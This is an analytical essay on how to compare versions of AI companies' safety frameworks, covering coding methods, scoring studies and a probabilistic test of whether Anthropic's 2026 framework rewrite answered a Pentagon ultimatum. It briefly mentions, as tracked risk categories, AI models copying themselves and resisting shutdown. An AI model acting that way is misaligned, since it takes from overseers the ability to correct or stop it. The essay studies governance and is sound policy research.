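Comparing versions requires a dated copy of each one. Anthropic lists its versions online with the date each took effect, and for most of its recent updates it adds a redline, a copy that marks every insertion and deletion. It lists no redline for version 3.0, the largest revision, although one would have been hard to read because the company rewrote the whole document.

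A company's change log is a good guide but can't replace comparing the texts, since the company decides what to mention. Outside archives make that comparison easier. ConductAtlas (2026), which stores and compares dated copies of companies' web pages, recorded a change to OpenAI's safety standards page on 5 September. Several links to safety documents had disappeared and a "Load more" button had been added. The archive rated the change as low severity. Most edits are similarly minor, which makes it easy to overlook an important one.

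Related documents belong in the collection too, because a commitment can move from one to another. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk under its framework and planned to deal with them through its terms of service instead. A reader who compared only the two versions of the framework would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had dropped the subject. OpenAI also published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone tracking OpenAI's commitments now has to read both frameworks.

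The next step is to split each text into separate commitments, each with one action and one condition that triggers it. OpenAI's first framework tracked a single risk called "model autonomy". Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) split it into three. An AI system's ability to speed up AI research kept its own capability thresholds and required safeguards. The ability to work unsupervised for long periods, and the ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting such thresholds. Comparing model autonomy as a single item would hide that only one of the three kept full protection.

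### Coding the changes

The coder then marks each commitment as stronger, weaker, unchanged or removed. The coder can choose by comparing the conduct each version allows. A commitment is stronger if the new wording forbids something that the old wording allowed, and allows nothing that the old wording forbade. It is weaker if the reverse is true. If both versions allow the same conduct, the commitment is unchanged, even if the wording differs. It is removed if nothing in the company's current documents covers it. If a new version is stricter in one respect and looser in another, the coder should split the commitment again.

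Suppose a company used to promise two weeks of testing for every new model and now promises "thorough" testing. The new commitment is weaker because it allows the company to stop after three days, even if the company actually tests for a month.

Two people should code the full list independently. It helps if someone else first removes the dates and version numbers, so that the coders don't simply assume the later text is the laxer one. Their rate of agreement needs a correction, because two people who both mark most items "unchanged" will often agree by luck. A standard correction is Cohen's kappa:

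κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the coders agree on 32 of 40 commitments, their observed agreement is 0.80. If each marked 60 per cent of the items unchanged, 20 per cent weaker, 10 per cent stronger and 10 per cent removed, they would agree on 42 per cent by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42), or about 0.66, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The eight disagreements are worth discussing individually, because they often involve wording that the company could also read in more than one way.

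Finally, the coders record what reason, if any, the company gave for each change. The table shows the method applied to seven real changes, using the change log in Anthropic's current framework and the text of OpenAI's second version.

| Framework | Earlier commitment | Later commitment | Code | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Full evaluations after at most three months of improvements to a model | Six months | Weaker | Frequent rounds left too little time for thorough testing |
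| Anthropic, 2.0 to 2.1 | Define the tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | None | Removed | It added needless complexity |
| Anthropic, 2.1 to 2.2 | Secure models against sophisticated insiders, except the most capable ones working for a state | No sophisticated insiders covered | Weaker | The threats at this level do not require it |
| OpenAI, first version to 2 | Track self-copying as part of model autonomy | Study it as a research category | Weaker | The account of the threat is not mature enough |
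| Anthropic, 3.0 to 3.1 | Freedom to pause at any time, unstated | The same freedom, stated | Unchanged | Readers had found the wording unclear |
| Anthropic, 3.1 to 3.2 | No power for the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report | The Trust can request one and must approve the reviewers | Stronger | None in the change log |
| Anthropic, 3.3 to 3.4 | No duty to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report | Anthropic must disclose every redaction | Stronger | None, but its previous report already did this |

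These rows illustrate the codes and are not a representative sample, so counting them would prove nothing. Even a complete count could mislead, since losing one commitment that can stop a release may matter more than gaining ten about paperwork. It is better to mark in advance which commitments could cost the company money or delay its work, and to look at those separately.

The first row also shows why it helps to check the company's compliance record. When Anthropic introduced version 2.0, it disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. That version doubled the interval to six months. The stated reason is plausible, since rushed testing can miss dangerous abilities, but the company did relax the rule soon after breaking it.

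Careful coders will disagree about how to classify some changes. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that dramatically accelerate AI research. In version 3.4, the company decided that if progress stays constant only because AI tools make up for a slowdown elsewhere, this would not count as dramatic acceleration, however much the tools contributed. One coder might call the threshold weaker because it now applies in fewer cases, while another might call it unchanged because Anthropic says it was always meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement. The classification matters because Anthropic's remaining pause commitments apply only to models that cross this threshold. A reader who compared only the paragraphs about pausing would miss the change.

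### Anthropic's pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic's framework was built around a pause commitment. In version 2.2, Anthropic described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk "below acceptable levels". More capable models required stronger safeguards. If the company could not put the next set of safeguards in place in time, it had to pause development and deployment, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

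Version 3.0 dropped that commitment. Anthropic now promises to delay a model only in two situations, set out in an appendix to the current version:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has a "highly capable" model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The duty ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.
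- **Every relevant competitor is careful.** There is strong evidence that all developers with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments for their safety. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.

The appendix also covers the case where a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost. Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay.

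Neither promise to delay applies when a close rival has weak safeguards. Anthropic would lose the most by waiting in that situation, which is also the one that led it to rewrite the policy. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover, but this leaves the decision to its leaders. As written, the pause commitment now gives outsiders the least assurance when competition is most intense.

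The old commitment was less absolute than many people thought. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepted that the policy had been easy to read as a promise to pause unilaterally, and wrote that "Anthropic is responsible for that". A coder who reads only the headline commitment will therefore overstate the change.

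The change still weakens the policy considerably. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to pause unless it first changed the policy, whereas it can now proceed unless one of two narrow conditions applies. Changing the old policy would also have been visible, and the company would have had to justify it.

Other parts of the rewrite deserve different codes. GovAI stresses that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and gave up a promise about future ones. For example, Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry meet RAND Security Level 4, a demanding computer security standard, for the most capable models. Its own plan at that stage is to carry out ambitious security research projects, which commits it to trying but not to meeting the standard.

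In return, Anthropic added Risk Reports and public safety goals. If the company justifies proceeding partly by pointing to risks that rivals create anyway, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. It must also acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms. These requirements make a decision to proceed easier to criticise but don't prevent it.

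### Competitor clauses at other companies

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety policy saying it may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that real-world risks had changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

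OpenAI itself judges whether most of these conditions are met. Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition for outsiders because they can see whether it happens. If OpenAI relaxed a requirement in response to a rival without publicly saying so, it would break its own rule.

If a model reaches a "Critical" capability level, OpenAI's framework still requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. This commitment can conflict with the competitor clause, since a rival's release could give OpenAI grounds to lower the standard it must meet to end the pause.

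This rule soon became relevant when OpenAI said in August 2026 that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed that it had and described the stronger safeguards the model required. OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework at that point, though it had announced the rewrite two weeks earlier. A version that appears after a company has come up against its strictest rule deserves particularly close comparison, and the first thing to check will be whether the new version keeps the instruction to halt.

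In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This condition is broader than OpenAI's clause, which applies only if a rival releases something dangerous first.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, the company had to stop developing a model that posed a critical risk, but a model posed such a risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival had already released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model might not meet that condition, and Meta would not have to stop. The definition could therefore work as a competitor clause even though it didn't mention competitors.

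Later evidence suggests that both companies have loosened their commitments. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June, lists them with Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that have "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by adding conditions about competitors. This category includes quite different changes, since Anthropic removed a general pause commitment, while OpenAI kept its instruction to halt and added a way to lower its requirements.

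Any company might relax its safeguards if a rival pulled ahead. A company that publishes a competitor clause, instead of staying silent, lets customers and regulators see when this might happen. But it can then hardly claim that this part of its policy is independent of commercial pressure.

### What three scoring studies found

Few readers have time to code every framework themselves. Researchers have scored many companies at once, although each study measures something slightly different.

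The most detailed study of the texts comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best score achieved on each criterion would reach 54 per cent, so much of the shortfall is not due to unsolved technical problems.

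The largest gap was in risk governance, where the median was 20 per cent and the combined best practice reached 75 per cent. Risk governance is the part of the study most relevant to independence, since it covers who makes safety decisions and who can challenge them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. Most scored zero for having a senior executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

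Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without a clear justification. They warned that several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. They published the score, supporting quotations and their reasoning for all 780 combinations of company and criterion, so readers can check the results. But they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they took the benchmark from earlier work by some of the same researchers. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its score of 34 per cent no longer describes the current text.

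The *AI Safety Index* covers much more than safety frameworks. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Overall, Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. For their safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

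The reviewers called the retreat from pause commitments a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's overall grade was the same as in the previous edition, published in winter 2025, before the company dropped its pause commitment. An average of many indicators can easily hide a change in one important rule, so an unchanged grade is poor evidence that the policy hasn't changed.

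The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI policy, so it isn't a neutral judge of AI companies. In 2023 it organised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its indicators include whether a company endorsed the October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which the institute also organised, and whether the company took part in the institute's survey. The expert panel provides some protection against bias, but the institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the seven experts disagreed or recalculate the results with one expert's grades left out.

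In 2023 leading AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing and security. A third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), examined whether companies had kept them. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording where possible, and scored 16 companies on evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored 83 per cent and Apple 13 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent.

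The lowest average score, 17 per cent, was for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Eleven companies scored zero because the researchers found no adequate public documentation. Those companies may still have protected the files, since companies have good reasons not to publish the details of their security. The study is therefore better evidence of how much companies disclose than of what they do.

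Wang and colleagues also noticed a change in the scope of the commitments. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than any in the industry. When more companies signed in September, the government changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The new wording was stronger for a company behind the leader, because its next model could be covered without setting an industry record, but made little difference to the leader. A coder may therefore need to record a different result for each company, even when they all sign the same text.

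### The companies' case for flexibility

OpenAI (2023) called the first version of its framework a "living document", and Anthropic has used the same phrase. Both argue that rules written for one generation of models can be wrong for the next. One reason OpenAI gave for its 2025 revision was that it was releasing models more often and needed tests it could run at that pace.

Anthropic can point to specific rules that worked badly. Its first framework required a safety margin covering a sixfold increase in effective computing power, which combines the amount of computing with how efficiently a company uses it. The company later concluded that nobody could yet predict such a margin with confidence, so it replaced the number with a general requirement for informal estimates. It now says that fixed lists of future safeguards are too rigid, and that a developer should instead make a strong argument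 that its system is safe. The employee who led the 2026 rewrite felt that some old requirements had been "distorting our safety efforts".

This is a reasonable case for changing how a company tests its models. Stelling and colleagues, who criticize vague wording, accept that discretion may be practical when the technology is so uncertain. But a requirement for a "strong argument" doesn't specify who decides whether the argument is strong enough. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of good risk assessment and says that outside bodies should ideally judge, but until they do, the company has that discretion.

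A vaguer rule can be weaker or merely more realistic. One way to tell is to ask whether the company could have followed the old rule if it had been willing to accept the consequences. Anthropic could not have calculated a reliable sixfold margin however much it spent, so dropping the number gave up little protection. It could have kept its three-month testing interval by hiring more staff or delaying other work. It could also have kept its pause commitment, though possibly with enormous harm to the business and, in its view, to safety. Changing the interval and the pause commitment spared the company these consequences, so those changes are more relevant to a claim of independence.

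Clearer wording can make the judgement harder still. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on the website AI Lab Watch, called the 2025 version "clearly better" because it connected tests and safeguards more sensibly. The essay also said the framework was not much of a commitment, because it included too little about how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. Both judgements can be right, so a coder should record quality and strictness in separate columns.

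### Wording, conduct and motive

Policy texts are a limited guide to what companies do. Anthropic dropped its general pause commitment in February 2026, then delayed its next model in November without saying that the framework required it to. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei was prepared to wait longer if safety and security had not improved enough by January. Anyone who judged Anthropic only by its weaker wording would probably not have expected the delay. But because it was voluntary, customers and regulators cannot rely on Anthropic doing the same again.

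OpenAI, by contrast, may have done less than its framework required. If a model is Critical, the framework requires the company to halt further development. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and told reporters in August that it was also holding back its largest planned training run and had stopped "a significant number" of research workloads related to Astra and cyberattacks. It had not yet confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, so a partial pause did not necessarily break the rule. To settle the matter, an investigator would need to know exactly what work continued and when OpenAI's staff first had good evidence that the model had crossed the threshold, neither of which appears in any version of the framework.

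Motive is even harder to determine from the text. In version 3.0, Anthropic removed a duty that competition could have made very expensive. It also released that version during its dispute with the Pentagon, although it denies any connection. The text would be the same whether or not that denial is true, so testing it requires evidence about when the company began the rewrite and what else was happening at the time.

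## Testing whether a policy change answered a particular event

On Tuesday 24 February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until Friday to lift its last restrictions on military use of Claude. The same day, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety framework, which dropped the earlier pause commitment. Journalists quickly connected the two events, but Anthropic denied any link.

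The dates alone can't show whether the Pentagon's ultimatum caused Anthropic to change its safety framework. The Pentagon wanted changes to a different document, the company's usage policy, and the pressure had begun months before the ultimatum. An outsider has to establish when each event happened, then work out what they would expect to see under each possible explanation.

### The demand and the deadline

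The best account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the facts neither side contested. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 the usage policy for these agencies was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

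In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

From 4 December to 4 March, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The argument became public that month, when Amodei published a long essay on the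 dangers of AI in surveillance and weapons.

At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors had never raised them. He said that if Anthropic did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the department's partners and other agencies from working with the company. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to the country or as indispensable to it, and this inconsistency later counted against the government in Judge Lin's court.

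### A new safety framework on the same day

Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* pointed out that neither the announcement of version 3.0 nor the accompanying interview in Time mentioned the Pentagon. Anthropic was open about competition in the policy and in Time, where its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

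The company's denial of a link to the Pentagon is harder to trace. An early version of CNN's story, carried by the Canadian broadcaster CP24, said the connection was unclear and that Anthropic had not immediately responded. The updated version, Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported that the change was "separate and unrelated", and attributed this to an unnamed "source familiar with the matter". It also quoted an Anthropic spokesperson on the record, who praised the new policy's transparency but did not address the Pentagon.

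Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* reports that Anthropic told the Wall Street Journal the change was unrelated to the negotiations. None of these accounts names an executive who said so, which makes it hard to hold anyone to the denial if contrary evidence appears.

The denial is also narrow, covering the talks with the Pentagon but not politics in general. According to Duffy and Eadicicco, Anthropic's announcement described the old policy as out of step with Washington's anti-regulatory climate. That climate made a law binding Anthropic's rivals less likely, and so made the old commitments harder to keep, even though it was not a threat against Anthropic.

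CNN reported that the new framework came "a day after" the ultimatum, although the dates in its own story and in the court order put both on the same Tuesday. Either way, Anthropic had too little time after the ultimatum to rewrite the whole document and prepare the public safety goals that accompanied it. If the Pentagon influenced the content, it must have done so during the earlier months of negotiation.

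### The designation and the two lawsuits

Amodei refused the demand in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

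Anthropic went to court on 9 March. It needed two cases because the department had relied on two statutes, and only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, can review designations under one of them.

In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a law about sabotage to an open disagreement over contract terms. Her ruling still allows the department to buy its AI from another company.

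Anthropic lost its D.C. Circuit case, however, by a 2–1 vote. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused to suspend the designation in April, heard argument in May, and ruled on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the wording of the 2018 procurement law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On this reading, Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk even if its intentions were good. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, did not think the law reached "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

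On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree. For now, one designation is void and the other remains in force.

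### Four explanations for version 3.0

Anthropic might have rewritten its safety framework because of the Pentagon, its competitors, a long-standing plan to revise it, or a combination of these, and each explanation predicts something different.

| Explanation | Timing | Drafting history | Content | Rivals' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the Pentagon | The release follows a demand or threat | Work begins, or changes direction, after autumn 2025 | The new text gives the department something it asked for | Companies with no Pentagon dispute keep their frameworks as they are |
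| Response to competitors | The release follows rivals' progress or their looser rules | Drafts and memos discuss rivals | The company drops duties that are costly to carry alone | Rivals loosen similar commitments, with or without a dispute |
| Long-planned revision | A calendar or a coming model sets the date | Drafts from before autumn 2025 resemble the final text | The company replaces rules its staff found unworkable, and adds some stricter ones | No particular pattern |
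| A mix | Competition or planning explains the change, and the Pentagon affects the date | The text is settled, but the date or a few clauses move late | Most changes fit another explanation, and one or two suit the department | Rivals loosen similar commitments |

The content of version 3.0 fits a response to competition well, since the main thing it removed was a duty to pause even if rivals did not. It also fits a long-planned revision, because Anthropic had since 2024 been replacing rules it considered unworkable. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Time, in remarks quoted by Engadget, that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with what the models could do. That would have been a reason for a rewrite whatever the Pentagon wanted.

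The Pentagon explanation fits the content of the change less well. The department wanted two restrictions removed from the usage policy, but version 3.0 left both in place, and two days later Amodei publicly refused to lift them. The passages that Judge Lin quotes from Michael's memorandum justifying the designation do not mention the pause commitment, which weakens the indirect explanation that a military customer worried a pause would interrupt its supply of new models. In those passages, he complained about Anthropic's contract terms, its statements to the press, its alleged wish to approve operations, and an executive's question about Claude's use in one.

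Pentagon pressure is much easier to see in the usage policy. During the negotiations, Anthropic agreed to remove most of its remaining restrictions on military use, and it would have had little reason to do so without the department's demand. Gizmodo, citing the news site Semafor, also reports that Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence. By the counterfactual definition, these concessions depended on the Pentagon, although Anthropic kept the two restrictions it considered essential. The contract drafts are a better place to look for the department's influence than the safety framework, which was the focus of press coverage that week.

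Drafting history would be the best evidence for choosing between the explanations. To rule out the department's pressure as the cause, a draft would have to predate autumn 2025, when the department first made its demand. A draft from January 2026 would show only that Anthropic was not reacting to the later ultimatum.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Calculating with rough probabilities can show how far a coincidence in timing should change someone's mind. A likelihood ratio states how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. To update the odds of an explanation, multiply them by that ratio:

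odds after = odds before × P(evidence if the explanation is true) / P(evidence if it is false)

The inputs below are illustrative. Suppose that, before looking at the dates, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent probability (odds of 1 to 9) that version 3.0 was a response to the Pentagon.

Under two assumptions, the release date raises the probability that the change was a response to the ultimatum from 10 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the change was a response, suppose there was a 60 per cent chance that Anthropic would release it in the week of the ultimatum. If it was not, suppose the release was equally likely to fall on any of 62 working days (about three months), which gives a chance of 5/62, or about 8 per cent, that it would fall in that five-day week. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.081, or about 7.4, which raises the odds from 0.11 to 0.83.

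Version 3.0 did not concede what the Pentagon had demanded. Suppose the chance of it leaving out that concession was 10 per cent if it was a response and 90 per cent if it was unrelated. The likelihood ratio is then 0.10 / 0.90, or one ninth. The odds that it was a response fall from 0.83 to 0.09, which is a probability of about 8 per cent.

After looking at the evidence, the reader is therefore slightly less suspicious than before. A reader who stopped after the first step would have thought it almost as likely as not that the policy change was a response to the Pentagon.

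Anthropic's denial barely changes the probability that it gave in to the Pentagon, because a company that had given in would probably deny it too. If such a company would deny it 90 per cent of the time, and one that had not given in would deny it 99 per cent of the time, the probability falls from 8.4 to 7.7 per cent.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were. The denial is not included.

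| Input | Original value | Lower value and result | Higher value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a response before seeing the evidence | 10% | 2% gives 2% | 25% gives 22% |
| Chance of a release that week, if a response | 60% | 30% gives 4% | 90% gives 12% |
| Working days on which an unrelated release could have come | 62 | 20 gives 3% | 124 gives 16% |
| Chance of no concession, if a response | 10% | 2% gives 2% | 50% gives 31% |

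The last row has the widest range of results, so the most important question is how surprising it would be for a response to the Pentagon to leave out what the Pentagon asked for. That depends on what "response" means. If Anthropic was trying to satisfy the demand, leaving out the concession would be very strange. If it wanted to make a general show of flexibility, the omission would be much less strange, and a 50 per cent chance of it might be a fair estimate. The starting probability is the second most important factor, and people who already distrust the company will reasonably disagree about it with people who don't.

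The evidence is more consistent with the narrower suspicion that Anthropic had already written version 3.0 for other reasons and that the dispute affected only when it was published. The company might have hoped, for example, that the Pentagon story would draw attention away from the loss of the pause commitment. The missing concession isn't evidence against this theory, because the theory doesn't predict one. A reader who gives the theory a starting probability of 5 per cent and uses the same figures for the date ends up at 28 per cent.

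The timing also gives some reason to doubt this theory. As Gizmodo observed, Anthropic was earning public goodwill that week by standing up to the government, so it was a bad moment to announce a weaker safety policy. A company free to choose its date might well have waited, so the date may already have been fixed, or Anthropic may have had some reason to hurry.

The date is also weaker evidence than 5/62 suggests, because journalists noticed the coincidence after it had happened. The release would have looked suspicious in other weeks too, such as the week of Hegseth's January order, the week in February when Amodei discussed AI and weapons with the New York Times, or the week of the formal designation. Counting those three weeks and the actual one, an unrelated release had a 20/62 chance, or 32 per cent, of landing in a suspicious week. Even if a genuine response had an 80 per cent chance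 of doing so, the likelihood ratio is only about 2.5, and the final probability is 3 per cent instead of 8.

A reader looking for investor pressure could also have found a coincidence, since Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, as Engadget noted. Large AI companies have so many deals and disputes that almost any policy change will fall close to one. The best protection is to decide which events count, and how close they must be, before looking at the date of the change.

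### Companies that loosened their policies without a dispute

If companies often loosen their safety frameworks without a quarrel with the Pentagon, the quarrel is less necessary to explain why Anthropic loosened its own. In 2025 OpenAI added its competitor clause, and Google DeepMind and Meta published frameworks with conditions of their own, though none of them was in a public dispute with the Pentagon at the time. Their behaviour fits the prediction in the competition row and is one reason to start with a probability as low as 10 per cent. Because the starting probability already reflects this evidence, a reader should not count it again later in the calculation.

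A second comparison is OpenAI, which announced a deal to supply the Pentagon in February 2026, hours after the department cut ties with Anthropic, yet kept the safety framework it had adopted in April 2025. Evidently, a company could satisfy the department without loosening its framework. The comparison is limited because OpenAI had already given itself room to lower its requirements, and it faced no threat that it might have wanted to ease with a conciliatory gesture.

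Competition explains the direction of Anthropic's change better than its timing. OpenAI had adopted its clause ten months earlier, so something else must explain why Anthropic acted in February rather than the previous summer. An upcoming model release, a slow approval process or pressure from the Pentagon could each explain the timing.

Anthropic's admission that competition influenced the decision is fairly good evidence that it did, since the admission damaged the company's reputation for putting safety first. But that week, admitting to competition was much less embarrassing than admitting to having yielded to Hegseth, so an honest company and one hiding a Pentagon motive might have given the same explanation. The admission is therefore better evidence that competition was one cause than that it was the only one.

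### Google's weapons pledge

Google's change to its AI principles is a useful test of the method because it did give military customers something they could want. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, announced the new principles in a blog post that cited global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together on AI that supports national security.

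The principles limited what Google would build and for what purpose, so they resembled a usage policy more than a safety framework. The explanation to test is that Google removed the pledge in order to win military and national security work under the new administration. Google made the change on the eleventh working day after Trump's inauguration on 20 January.

A fair comparison starts with the same odds of 1 to 9 and the same 60 per cent chance that a real response would come within those eleven days. An unrelated change would have had about an 18 per cent chance (11/62) of coming then. The likelihood ratio for the date is therefore 3.4, less than half of Anthropic's, because the period is longer.

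The content now counts in the opposite direction, because Google gave up the restriction that stood in the way of weapons work. If a real response had a 90 per cent chance of dropping that restriction and an unrelated change had a 10 per cent chance, the likelihood ratio is 9. The content alone would raise the probability of a real response from 10 per cent to 50 per cent, and the two pieces of evidence together raise it to 77 per cent.

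| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 10% |
| After the date | 45% | 27% |
| After the content | 8% | 77% |

Google's change is much more likely than Anthropic's to have been a response to the pressure in question, even though its timing looks less suspicious. Someone who judged the two companies by timing alone would rank them in the wrong order.

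The 77 per cent doesn't show which kind of military demand influenced Google. Its rivals had already loosened their limits on military use. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies that November. Google could have been responding to those companies, to the new president, or to both. The timing could also have been routine, because Google made the announcement alongside its annual report on responsible AI.

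Google won a Pentagon contract five months later, and it may have wanted to remove an obstacle to such work. But Anthropic won a contract at the same time while prohibiting autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, so the Pentagon was evidently not yet insisting that suppliers drop every restriction.

### How courts look for a hidden motive

Judges often have to decide whether an official's stated reason is the real one. Two US Supreme Court decisions issued on 11 January 1977 still shape how they do it.

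*Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* concerned a Chicago suburb that refused to rezone land for racially integrated housing. The Court listed kinds of evidence that could reveal a discriminatory purpose, including the decision's effect, its historical background, the sequence of events leading up to it, departures from normal procedure or from the usual reasons for such decisions, and what the decision-makers said at the time. The developer lost because the evidence did not prove that discrimination had motivated the village.

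*Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* concerned a teacher who lost his job after telling a radio station about a school dress code. The school board also had other complaints about him. The Court held that the teacher first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. If he did, the board could still win by proving that it would have reached the same decision without the speech. This second step is essentially the counterfactual test of independence, with the burden of proof on the board.

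Judge Lin applied a version of the same two steps, which she took from a later case, *Hartman v. Moore*. She emphasised that the government had to show it *would* have punished Anthropic anyway, not just that it *could* have. On pretext, she relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Supreme Court rejected the Trump administration's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

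The table compares the evidence she found about the government with what is known about Anthropic's release of version 3.0.

| Type of evidence | The government's treatment of Anthropic | Anthropic's version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Michael wrote the supporting memorandum one working day after Hegseth announced the designation. | The release came on the day of the ultimatum, months after the Pentagon first made its demand. |
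| History | Anthropic had received a security clearance and consistent praise under the same restrictions. | Anthropic had loosened several commitments in earlier versions, but had kept the pause commitment. |
| Procedure | The wrong official assessed the risk, and nothing in the record discussed milder measures. | Records of the board's approval and its consultation with the Trust would show whether Anthropic followed its own rules. |
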